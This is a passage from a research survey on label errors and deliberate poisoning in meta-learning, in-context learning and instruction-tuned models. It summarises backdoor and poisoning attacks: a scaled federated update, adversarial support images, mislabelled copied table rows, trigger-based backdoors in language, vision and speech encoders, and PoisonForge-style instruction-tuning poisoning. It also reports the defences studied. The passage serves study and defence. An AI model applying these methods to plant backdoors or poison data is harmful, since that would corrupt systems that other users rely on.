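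Liang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong query labels in meta-training could mislead TraNFS. Galjaard and colleagues leave three problems to future work: one-way errors, images from outside the classes, and wrong labels at adaptation. ATS, the scheduler that selects whole tasks, needs clean validation tasks. None of these papers tests a model with unknown errors in both meta-training and adaptation, which are likely when the same annotators label the training tasks and the new ones.

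In principle, contrastive meta-training could produce the encoder, and a TraNFS-style transformer could compute the prototypes. But training the transformer requires knowing which training labels are wrong, so it would still need some clean tasks to learn from.

### Pretrained encoders and examples in a prompt

All of these rankings come from small image networks, mostly with four convolutional layers. Few-shot systems now usually start from a large pretrained model, and the 2025 and 2026 studies of such models test other methods and kinds of data, so it is still unknown whether prototypical networks tolerate label errors better than MAML on a modern encoder.

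Some current methods prevent encoder damage by not training the encoder. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes both encoders of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and trains only a prompt of 16 vectors. It uses whole training sets, whereas earlier similar work used 16 images per class. Mislabelled examples can still harm adaptation when the encoder is fixed. *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises*, discussed earlier in connection with unsuitable support images, reported sharp losses in models pretrained on large datasets.

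The type of label error still matters when the encoder is updated. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fine-tuned a text encoder on 2,818 labelled questions. Replacing 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. A simple word-count classifier trained on the same wrong labels lost 6.9 and 10.1 points, so the pretrained encoder was more robust. Each of the encoder's results comes from a single training run. Consistent confusions did more harm than random errors here, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiments, probably because the model had to tell apart the same classes whose labels had been confused.

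Language models can also learn a task from labelled examples in the prompt, which serve as a support set. This in-context learning does not change the model's parameters, so a wrong label can harm only the current task. Estimates of that harm differ widely.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) cites Min and colleagues' 2022 finding that randomly labelling the examples in a prompt barely reduces accuracy, which suggests that models use the examples mainly to learn the format. Its own experiments gave every example the same label, as a faulty data export might. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Even when the labels were varied nonsense words, the models became more likely to answer with those words. Random errors drawn from the correct set of labels do not have this effect, because every valid answer still appears in the prompt.

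The result also changes when the model has to infer a rule from the examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) corrupted one example in each prompt. Accuracy fell even when the other seven examples were correct, and the wrong answers tended to follow the corrupted example's rule. The two findings are compatible because a model has only the labels to learn an unfamiliar rule from, but needs little from them when it can already do the task, such as judging whether a review is positive.

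The effect of consistent errors also depends on prior knowledge. A separately trained head can fit completely inverted labels, as the linear account showed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested prompts that swap "positive" and "negative" in every example, and concluded that small language models cannot learn the swap.

Meta-training can make in-context learners less sensitive to label errors. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) reports that a model trained for in-context learning remained robust when a quarter of the labels in its context were wrong, and suggests that such training makes the model rely less on the link between inputs and labels. Further training on the examples can also help. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) replaced correct multiple-choice answers with wrong ones and found its tuning method more accurate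 than plain in-context learning at error rates of up to 75%, though this does not mean that its accuracy stayed high.

The most favourable results come from TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data that predicts from labelled rows in a single pass. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, found it highly robust on binary classification problems as the share of wrong labels rose. *TabPFN* (2025), a separate statistical study, found that the model nearly matched the best possible classifier with 30% of the labels wrong, given at least 5,000 examples. The rule from the linear account suggests why so many examples help. Randomly flipping 30% of binary labels shrinks the average label for a given input to 40% of its original value, so a learner needs about six times as many examples (1/0.4²) for the same precision. A table with thousands of rows may have enough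 examples to meet this need, unlike a support set of 25 images.

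## Deliberate attacks on multi-task and meta-learning

Accidental label errors partly cancel out because, unlike an attacker's changes, they aren't chosen for their effect. The damage an attacker can do depends on what they control. An attacker who controls a few training tasks, or one participant in federated training, can damage parameters that every user shares. Controlling only the examples that a finished model adapts to takes much less access, but limits the harm to one task at a time.

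### Poisoning one task to harm another

Zhao, An and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning*, carried out what they describe as the first study of the vulnerability of multi-task learning. The models they attacked have no shared encoder. Each task k has a full weight vector w_k of its own, and a K × K matrix Ω, learned from the data, records how closely the tasks are related. Leaving out an ordinary penalty on large weights, the usual objective is

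$$\min_{W,\,\Omega}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k(w_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(W\Omega^{-1}W^\top\big),\qquad \Omega\succeq 0,\ \ \mathrm{tr}(\Omega)=1$$

where W has one column per task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when tasks that Ω marks as related have similar weights. For a given W, the best Ω is proportional to (WᵀW)^{1/2}. Substituting it back turns the penalty into the squared sum of the singular values of W, which is smallest when the weight vectors lie along a few common directions. Learning the relationships therefore has much the same effect as sharing a small encoder, and it exposes the tasks to each other in much the same way.

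Zhao and colleagues treat the attack as a problem with two levels. The attacker chooses data, and the learner then refits all tasks and their relationships:

$$\max_{\tilde D}\ \sum_{k\in T}L_k\big(w_k^*\big)\qquad\text{where } (W^*,\Omega^*) \text{ minimise the joint objective on data that include } \tilde D$$

Here T is the set of tasks the attacker wants to harm, and D̃ is the data the attacker places in the tasks it can reach. A direct attack poisons the target tasks themselves, while an indirect attack poisons other tasks. An indirect attack could therefore harm a hospital that guards its own records well, through poisoned records at another hospital whose data trains the same model.

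The difficulty for the attacker is that every change to D̃ changes the solution for all tasks. Retraining after each trial change would be slow. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, PATOM, uses the fact that the gradient of the learner's objective F is zero at its solution and must stay zero when a poisoned input x changes. For a fixed Ω, this gives

$$\frac{\partial W^*}{\partial x}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial W^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial W\,\partial x}$$

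and the chain rule then gives the effect of x on the loss of the target tasks.

A small example shows how an attack on one task can harm another. There are two tasks with isotropic inputs and two measurements each, and λ = 0.5. Task 1 has coefficients (1, 0) and its data are unaltered. Task 2 should have the same coefficients, but an attacker changes its labels so that its coefficients become (1, t).

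| t | Learned weights of task 1 | Signal lost by task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | (0.67, 0) | 11% |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.25) | 31% |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.25) | 63% |
| 5 | (0.03, 0.13) | 96% |

The 11% in the first row is ordinary shrinkage from the penalty. At t = 1, the learned Ω still implies a correlation of 0.87 between the poisoned task and task 1, because the model estimates their relationship from the poisoned data. As with the shared encoder, large labels cause most of the harm, and rescaling them would limit it.

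On real datasets, Zhao and colleagues found that both direct and indirect attacks significantly degraded performance on the target tasks. The tasks under attack were always strongly correlated, and they suggest that a defence could use this. But a high correlation is weak evidence of an attack, because related tasks are also strongly correlated when no one has attacked them. In the example, the correlation is 1 when both tasks are clean.

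The formulation favours the attacker because it assumes access to the data of every task, which is needed to solve the inner problem. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, studied data poisoning in federated learning, where participants do not share their data.

### A backdoor from one participant

In federated meta-learning, a hostile participant controls both its data and its update. In *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020) tested whether such an attacker could plant a backdoor that survives adaptation. Adaptation might have removed the backdoor, because every user retrains the model on clean examples before using it.

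Their federation had four users, one of them hostile, all running Reptile. The server combined the updates of three users in each round. The honest users first trained the model to high accuracy, and the attacker then took part in only one round. The attacker trained on images from one or more "backdoor" classes, each image with a small visual mark and the label of another class, the target. On miniImageNet, for example, marked photographs of yawls, a type of sailing boat, were labelled "arctic fox". The attacker also trained on correctly labelled images of other classes, which kept up the model's general performance.

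The attacker also multiplied the update by three before sending it. If the server gives three updates equal weight, the attacker's change then reaches the model undiluted.

The table shows how often the model classified new marked images as the target class, just after the attack and after further training by honest users only. Random guessing in these five-class tasks would give 20%.

| Where honest users had correctly labelled images of the backdoor classes | Omniglot: just after, then 50 rounds later | miniImageNet: just after, then 100 rounds later |
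|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 77%, then 50% | 55%, then 48% |
| In meta-training | 83%, then 50% | 50%, then 42% |
| In meta-training and adaptation | 75%, then 40% | 32%, then 25% |

The rates were higher on the marked images that the attacker had trained on, especially for miniImageNet, where the rate fell only from 74% to 68% after 100 rounds in the first setting. Including correct examples in adaptation helped, mainly on miniImageNet, but including them in meta-training hardly did.

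Chen and colleagues also tried adapting for 500 steps instead of 50. Without correct examples of the backdoor classes, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on Omniglot and about half the time on new miniImageNet images. Including those examples lowered the success rate by roughly 10 points on Omniglot and 20 on miniImageNet. The attack probably persists because no image in a clean support set carries the mark, so the gradient steps don't directly change the features that respond to it.

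The attack was much harder to notice on Omniglot than on miniImageNet. Accuracy on classes not used in meta-training stayed above 98% on Omniglot, but on miniImageNet it fell from over 60% to about 50%, which anyone tracking accuracy would see.

In these tests, the target class was always one of the task's five classes, and it came from meta-training. The tests therefore don't measure whether the backdoor affects a task made up entirely of new classes. If a user picked five of the 64 training classes at random, a given target would be among them only 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use several targets, or can know the victim's task in advance. In their example, an attacker finds photographs of a user's friend online and trains a face recognition system to accept impostors as that friend.

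A server could limit inflated updates with a robust aggregator, but many such rules need to inspect each user's update, which encrypted aggregation prevents. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a defence that each user applies alone, after downloading the model:

1. Mix the downloaded parameters with random ones, in the proportion 30% to 70%.
2. Discard the model's output layer, and classify each query image by its similarity to the user's own labelled support images, as matching networks do.
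3. Train the settings of this comparison with the encoder fixed, and then train both together on clean data.

The attack's success rate fell within a few passes to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing. When the user's task included correct examples of the backdoor classes, it fell to about 0% on Omniglot and 10% on miniImageNet.

The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on Omniglot, where accuracy on new classes stayed above 96%. On miniImageNet, accuracy fell to about 35%, compared with 50% for the poisoned model and over 60% before the attack. At 35%, a five-class model has lost most of what the federation learned. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better variant of matching networks might avoid this loss. The random mixing probably contributes too, since it removes useful features along with the backdoor.

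### Altering the support images of a finished model

An attacker with no access to meta-training can still tamper with the support set of a new task. In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) changed the images by amounts too small to notice, at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel on miniImageNet, and left all labels correct. They assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters and how it adapts.

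The attacker calculates how each pixel of a support image affects the adapted model's loss, then shifts the pixels to raise that loss. With MAML, this requires differentiating through every adaptation step. The attacker doesn't need the test images, because the original support images serve as a substitute. A greedy search selects which images to alter, adding the most damaging one at each step.

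The next table gives MAML's accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, counting only tasks on which the unattacked model scored above 55%.

| Altered support images, out of 25 | 1 adaptation step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| None, but adapting from random parameters | 23.4% | 23.4% | 27.5% |

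Altering ten images cancels the entire benefit of meta-training. Random noise of the same size on ten images lowers performance by about one point, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes. Deliberate changes also do more damage than accidental mislabelling. Altering five images lowered MAML's performance by 26 points after ten steps, while five random label errors lowered it by 10 points in experiments by Liang and colleagues, which used a different set-up.

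More adaptation steps made the model more resistant to attack, particularly when the attacker could alter only a few images. Attacks were also less effective on Omniglot tasks. Even when the attacker could change each pixel by much more, altering one image lowered accuracy by less than three points, and altering ten left it above 61%.

Xu and colleagues then targeted a single class. They cut MAML's accuracy on that class to around 10% by altering all five of its support images. Altering only images of a different class also lowered accuracy on the target class, so an attacker could make a model fail on cats by changing pictures of dogs. This effect was clearest with one adaptation step. Both attacks also worked on SNAIL, which reads the support examples as a sequence before labelling the query image.

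Prototypical networks were vulnerable when the attacker altered images of the target class, but hardly at all when the attacker could alter only images of another class. This is because, with the encoder fixed, a picture of a dog affects only the dog prototype and leaves the cat prototype unchanged. In MAML, by contrast, all support images contribute to the same gradient, which changes the parameters used for every class.

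### Why knowledge of the model matters

The white-box assumption is strong, and *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) tested attacks without it. The main target was Simple CNAPS, a few-shot learner that combines class prototypes with an encoder it adjusts to each task. The attacker made almost invisible changes to 20% of the images in each class, in support sets of up to 500 images.

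The joint attack optimises all the altered images together, through the whole adaptation process, so that their effects add up. The simpler "swap" attack takes a classifier that has already adapted, makes ordinary adversarial images that each fool it on their own, and then inserts those images into the support set. The swap attack needs much less computation because it never differentiates through adaptation.

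When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the joint attack was far stronger than the swap attack on all nine datasets. On query images that the attacker had not used, the joint attack removed between 24% of the model's accuracy on handwritten digits and 91% on aircraft, while the swap attack removed between 5% and 53%. Oldewage and colleagues report that the joint attack can push accuracy below chance.

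The advantage vanished when images made on one model were used against another, even though the two models were of the same type and their encoders differed only slightly. In some tests, the only difference was whether the layers that adjust the encoder to each task were switched on.

- With the whole support set altered and visible changes allowed, both attacks transferred well.
- With the whole set altered but mostly imperceptible changes, they became weaker against the second encoder.
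- With half the set altered, they became much weaker, even against the same encoder with its adjusting layers switched off. The joint attack did no better than the swap attack, and possibly a little worse.

These tests allowed changes at least six times as large as those in the white-box test, but the attack was still much less effective. Oldewage and colleagues tried several fixes, such as starting from the swap attack's images, varying the clean images during optimisation and randomly disabling parts of the model used to craft the attack. None made the joint attack transfer better than the swap attack. They suspected that the altered images work only in combination with one particular encoder and the clean images around them.

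The success of a realistic attack therefore depends largely on whether the attacker has a close copy of the model. Someone attacking a private system would gain nothing from the computationally intensive joint method, and would have to alter much of the support set for a modest effect. However, many few-shot systems use a published encoder unchanged. An attacker can download the same encoder, which brings the situation close to the white-box case.

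Keeping a model private also does not fully protect it from an attacker who can query it. Both attacks transferred significantly better when Oldewage and colleagues relabelled the support images with the target model's predictions before crafting the attacks. Tests on tabular models show that an attacker who can change labels may not need any of these steps.

### One copied row in a table

TabPFN and TabICL are similar transformers that use a table of labelled rows as their support set. TabPFN coped well with random label errors in the studies described earlier. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a single error in the worst place. To make the model misclassify a particular target row, the attacker replaces one row of the table with an exact copy of the target that carries the wrong label. The attacker needs write access to the table but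 no knowledge of the model.

Across 30 binary classification datasets, with at most 2,400 context rows, one such mislabelled copy reversed on average 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the correct label reversed almost none, so the wrong label caused the reversals. Performance on other rows barely changed, so monitoring overall accuracy would not reveal the attack.

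One row can outweigh thousands in TabPFN because the model's last step gives each context row a weight, with weights summing to one, and predicts by a weighted vote of their labels. Suppose the genuine rows give 80% of their weight to the correct label. A copy with the wrong label then needs more than 37.5% of the total weight to reverse the result, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Alparslan found that the copy also draws weight towards genuine rows of the wrong class. If this raised their share of the remaining weight from 20% to 40%, the copy would need only about 17%. In TabICL, the target row's features instead turn towards the average of the wrong class.

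Random errors rarely have this effect, because most of the rows similar to any given row keep their correct labels.

Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned tables. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, almost always gave the wrong answer. CatBoost, another tree method, did so about as often as the two transformers, and logistic regression hardly ever did. These results fit how the models work. Each tree in a standard random forest is trained on about 63% of the rows, so most trees are trained on the copy and can fit it exactly. Logistic regression has one set of weights for the whole table, and a single row barely changes them. So the weakness comes from being able to fit local exceptions, and meta-training did not create it.

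The timing differs from that of an attack on a conventional model, which has to train on the poisoned row. A tabular transformer reads the table when it makes a prediction, and the attacker can delete the row afterwards. Alparslan recommends controlling who can write to the table, recording which rows contributed to each prediction, and checking the table just before predicting. Such a check can easily find an exact copy, a conspicuous form that Alparslan chose deliberately, but it might miss a near-copy.

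The attacker may instead want to control the predictions for many future rows. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, planted backdoors in the context rows given to TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL for classifying network traffic as harmless or malicious. They gave some context rows an extreme, unnatural pattern of values and the label "harmless", and added the same pattern to malicious test rows. With ten poisoned rows in a context of 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of those test rows as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%.

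Changing labels without a pattern did far less damage. When Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious rows as harmless at a rate of 10%, both models stayed above 99% accuracy. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 fell to 98.9% and TabICL to 88.2%. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context caused no systematic loss, even when picking the most confusing rows.

The near-perfect backdoor might not work in practice, because rows with such extreme values would fail a simple range check and real network traffic may not be able to produce them. Nassiri and colleagues also included a conventional model, XGBoost, but trained it on clean data in the backdoor and relabelling tests, so its results aren't evidence that conventional training is safer.

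### False rewards for a meta-trained decision-maker

Some meta-trained transformers learn to choose actions rather than predict labels. A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards. In a new task, it starts with an empty history, acts, and adds each result to its context. Its parameters stay fixed, so an attacker who falsifies rewards is attacking its in-context learning.

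*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies reward poisoning mainly in the multi-armed bandit problem. The agent chooses 500 times among five options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average between 0 and 1, which the agent doesn't know. After 40% of its choices, the agent sees a false reward, shifted by an amount that depends on the arm. The paper measures regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

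Their defence, AT-DPT, adds a stage of adversarial training after ordinary meta-training. In each of 200 tasks, the transformer plays against an attacker:

1. The transformer acts while the attacker falsifies some of the rewards it sees.
2. The attacker adjusts the false rewards so as to lower the true reward that the transformer earns, with a penalty for exceeding a limit on the size of the shifts.
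3. The transformer trains to predict the truly best action from the falsified history.

After 20 rounds of training, Sasnauskas and colleagues tested the model on attackers it had not trained with. The table compares it with the original DPT and four standard bandit algorithms. Two of these are Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, and UCB, which chooses the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. The other two are versions of these algorithms designed to resist corrupted rewards, which the researchers tuned to perform better here.

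| Method | Regret, attacker trained against this method | Regret, random shifts | Regret, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The standard robust algorithms gained little, and a short calculation suggests why. The limit allows shifts of about 1.34 on each arm. If the attacker lowers the rewards of the best arm and raises the others in 40% of steps, each average moves by 0.54, enough to reverse the order of any two arms. Robust UCB drops the highest and lowest rewards before averaging, so its estimate is close to the median. The attacker can still move the median by up to 0.29 on each arm, which is enough to reverse a true difference of up to 0.58, and the two best of five arms typically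 differ by only 0.17.

AT-DPT can do better because it has learned what tasks normally look like. An arm whose rewards form two separate clusters, one outside the normal range, reveals the attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that knowing the task distribution makes implausible falsifications ineffective. Meta-training thus makes AT-DPT more robust, provided that new tasks resemble the training tasks.

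The protection also depends on the kind of attack. Under random shifts, AT-DPT did slightly worse than most of the other methods, and worse than it did against attackers trained to hurt it. An adaptive attacker, which observes the agent's behaviour and adjusts during the task, raised AT-DPT's regret to 88.1, close to that of the unprotected methods. Training against adaptive attackers lowered this to 37.1 but raised regret without any attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

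In linear bandits, where arms share features, the gain was larger. AT-DPT had a regret of 2.5 and a tuned robust algorithm had 35.4, each under an attacker trained against it.

Results in navigation tasks were less one-sided. In a small grid world with two goals, AT-DPT earned an average reward of 242 under its own attacker, and the original DPT earned 144 under its own. Natural policy gradient, a conventional method that needed 100 practice episodes in each new task, earned 229. The defence clearly lowered the reward when there was no attack, with AT-DPT earning 267 and DPT 307. In a 3D environment where the agent sees only small images, AT-DPT earned 105 under attack and PPO, a conventional method, earned 84. Without an attack, PPO earned 124 and AT-DPT 113, although the uncertainty on these figures is large.

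Like TraNFS and the ATS task scheduler, the defence depends on clean information during meta-training, because step 3 requires the correct action in every training task. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best choice, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2, and regret without an attack doubled to 25.9.

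## Whether damage from one poisoned task spreads in large pretrained models

Large language models learn many tasks without a separate head for each. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on written requests paired with good responses, and the request itself names the task, such as summarising an article or translating a sentence. Write I_k for the instruction of task k and θ for all the model's trainable weights. The objective is then

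$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(I_k,x_{ki}),\,y_{ki}\big)$$

An instruction-following model learns many tasks without a separate head w_k for each. In the linear account of encoder bias, a task's own head could absorb some errors, such as inverted labels, before they reached the encoder. In an instruction-following model, a poisoned task changes weights that every other task uses. The damage may still be confined to the poisoned task, because the instruction is part of the input and the model can learn to respond wrongly to that instruction alone. Experiments have found both confined damage and damage that spreads to other tasks.

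### How clean tasks can confine the poison

A toy model suggests one thing that could decide between the two. Represent each instruction by a vector φ_k of length 1, and suppose any two of these vectors have the same inner product c, which measures how similar the tasks are. Let v be the change that fine-tuning makes, and let v·φ_k be the model's tendency to produce the attacker's content on task k. Training pushes this tendency to 1 on the poisoned task and to 0 on m clean tasks. The smallest v that achieves both gives a new task, one absent from the training data, a tendency of

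$$\frac{c}{1+mc}$$

With c = 0.5, the new task's tendency is 50% with no clean tasks in the training data, 17% with four and under 5% with 20. The model learns from the clean tasks that the attacker's content doesn't belong in every task.

This protection can fail for tasks similar to the poisoned one. If c is only 0.1 for most pairs, but the new task has an inner product of 0.9 with the poisoned one, the new task's tendency is 89% even with 20 clean tasks. Real language models are not linear, but both effects are worth considering when comparing experiments.

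### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, measured how much an attack on one instruction-tuning task spreads to others. The attacker wants the model to mention a chosen thing, such as Guatemala or the year 1997, whenever it performs the target task. The task itself is the only trigger. In the main experiments, the target task was writing a poem from a title.

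The training set contained 50 examples from each of 20 clean tasks and ten from one poisoned task, which therefore supplied only 1% of the examples. To make the poison hard to notice, one language model wrote each response and a second scored how naturally the planted content fitted in. The attacker kept the best of up to three attempts.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each, varying the type of content, the number of mentions in each example, and whether the content was a fixed word or any member of a category. Two measures describe the results:

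- Attack success is the share of responses on the target task that contain the planted content.
- Spillover is the share of responses on 50 other tasks, none of them in the training data, that contain it.

The attack success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and versions. Every model except Mistral-7B exceeded 70% in its most vulnerable version, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The planted content spilled over into an average of 0.47% of responses on other tasks, or two or three in 500, and 6.6% in the worst case. The models never mentioned this content on those tasks before fine-tuning, so the poisoning caused the spillover. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, rising about as often as they fell.

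The poison generalised within the target task. In one version, the ten poisoned examples mentioned seven different years. The fine-tuned models used an average of 39 different years in their poems, and most of those years were not in the poisoned data. The models had learned a rule about mentioning years and applied it almost only to poems.

This is good evidence of containment, but the measure is narrow. The researchers detected spillover by searching for the planted words. They acknowledge that the search misses variants such as "Guatemalan", and it would also miss changes that don't involve those words, such as worse reasoning or a different tone. The benchmarks would reveal a large loss of knowledge, but because they are multiple-choice, they would reveal little about changes in how a model writes.

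Some tasks may also leave no room for the planted content. Even when the attack directly targeted stories that had to include given facts, its mean success was only 12.3%. Tasks that require only a category name leave even less room for a remark about Guatemala. Low spillover to such tasks could reflect their format as much as any separation inside the model. And because the spillover figure pools 50 tasks, it doesn't show what happens to the tasks most like poem writing, where the toy model predicts the most spread.

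The attack's success rate varied greatly with the fine-tuning method. Most experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. On three models, mean attack success was 43.1% with LoRA but 4.7% when all weights were trainable. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison in a small number of directions, while full training dilutes it. However, their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of trainable weights.

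Computing the training loss on the instructions as well as the responses also lowered the attack's mean success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. Neither result is much evidence about whether damage stays within the poisoned task, because a weaker attack leaves less damage to spread.

### A green square in six vision tasks

Poison was less well contained in a vision model that learns tasks from context. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) attacked a transformer that receives an example image, its desired output, and a new image. The model has to infer the task from the example and perform it on the new image. As with instruction tuning, the input identifies the task and all tasks share the same weights.

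The attacker fine-tuned the pretrained model on examples from one task, a quarter of which were poisoned. In the poisoned examples, the new image had a green square in one corner and the desired output was entirely green. The table shows the change in performance from the original model on unmarked images to the poisoned model on images with the green square. The last column shows results for a task the model had never trained on.

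| Poisoned task | Scene segmentation | Low-light enhancement | Rain removal | Noise removal | Depth estimation | Single-object segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene segmentation | −90% | −33% | −24% | −42% | Error +293% | −97% |
| Low-light enhancement | 0% | −42% | −20% | −29% | Error +18% | +4% |
| Rain removal | −2% | −18% | −56% | −34% | Error +32% | +4% |

Segmentation divides an image into labelled regions. For the three enhancement and removal tasks, the figures use a standard measure of image quality, in decibels.

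Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor spreads to similar tasks. Some of their results fit this conclusion, since poisoning scene segmentation ruined single-object segmentation, while poisoning the two image-restoration tasks left it intact. But they did not measure similarity separately from the damage. The attack on scene segmentation also used 5,000 poisoned samples, while the one on low-light enhancement used only 121, so the larger attack might have spread further whatever the tasks were.

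The paper also describes the effect of the two smaller attacks on other tasks as slight, which makes them look more confined to one task than they were. Elsewhere it suggests counting a loss of more than 30% as a successful attack, and by that standard, poisoning rain removal was also a successful attack on noise removal. Some of this loss may come from the square itself, which covers a tenth of the image and would probably hinder an unpoisoned model too.

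After the attack on scene segmentation, the score for single-object segmentation fell from 0.73 to 0.61 even on images without the square. Further training on one task can cause such a loss by itself, so a comparison with a model fine-tuned on clean segmentation data would have shown how much of it was due to the poison.

Abad and colleagues then poisoned two tasks in succession to make a backdoor that works on any task. When they poisoned scene segmentation first, the score on the unseen task fell by 100%, only slightly more than the 97% from poisoning segmentation alone. The attack was weaker when they poisoned rain removal before segmentation.

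### A sentiment backdoor in unrelated classifiers

Many users download a pretrained encoder and train only a new head on it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, asked what happens when that encoder contains a backdoor for a different task. They used BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5, four older language models, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Poison 1% of a set of film reviews by replacing the first word with a trigger, such as "Trump", and changing the label to the attacker's choice, positive or negative.
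2. Train the whole model on these reviews, then discard its head.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a new head on clean data for another task, such as sorting news by topic.
4. Compare the new classifier's outputs on ordinary test sentences with its outputs on the same sentences with the trigger as their first word.

The new classifiers tended to put all the triggered sentences into one class. The clearest case was a BERT encoder with a "negative" backdoor, reused to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. It labelled 99.88% of triggered entries as animals, compared with 6% of ordinary ones. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the "positive" backdoor pushed most triggered sentences towards "acceptable" and the "negative" one towards "unacceptable".

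A simple account explains why a single class wins. Suppose the trigger adds a large fixed vector d to the encoder's features. A new head with weights w_c for class c then gives that class a score of

$$w_c^\top\big(B(x)+d\big)=w_c^\top B(x)+w_c^\top d$$

If d is large enough, the second term dominates, and the model predicts the class with the largest w_cᵀd for every input. The user's clean data cannot correct this, because they don't contain the trigger in the role the attacker gave it. In plots of the features, triggered and ordinary sentences form clearly separate groups, which fits this account.

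The damage often spread, but not always. Zhang and colleagues measured it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of outputs, which is zero when they are identical. In BART, the divergence stayed below 0.05 on eight of ten further tasks with the "positive" backdoor, but exceeded 0.5 on seven of the ten with the "negative" backdoor.

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count an effect on a different task as a form of persistence, which is a measure of an attack's strength. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a problem for the attacker, because a classifier that predicts animals everywhere will make its user suspicious, so they looked for a way to confine the backdoor.

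Their method trains the backdoor together with four "correction" tasks, each with its own head. In these tasks, the trigger replaces the first word of every sentence but the labels stay correct. The backdoor task gets 40% of the weight in the loss, and the correction tasks share the rest equally. On ten tasks that the attacker had not used, the divergence mostly fell below 0.1. When the attacker reused the "negative" BERT encoder to classify shop products, the divergence fell from 0.96 to 0.001. The backdoor still worked on film reviews more than 99% of the time.

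This is the most direct test of whether counterexamples confine poison. It also controls for odd wording, because sentences beginning with "Trump" were equally odd with and without the correction. The wording therefore cannot explain most of the original effect. But the poison was not fully confined, and in GPT-2 the divergence on one task fell only from 0.61 to 0.44. A defender cannot easily copy the method because it requires knowing the trigger.

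### Which component carries a backdoor

An experiment on speech shows that a reused encoder doesn't always pass on its backdoor. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a system that transcribes speech and estimates the speaker's emotion, gender and age. The system consists of an audio encoder, a language model, and a small connector that converts the encoder's output for the language model.

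The attacker adds a typewriter click to a few per cent of the training recordings and changes one of their labels. For transcription, the target output is a fixed sentence and the click repeats throughout the recording. For emotion recognition, the target output is "angry". The table shows how often the click produced the target output, depending on which parts of the model were trained on poisoned data.

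| Parts exposed to poisoned data | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder, then reused while the other parts trained on clean data | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Connector, then reused in the same way | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Language model, then reused in the same way | 0.0% | 17.2% |

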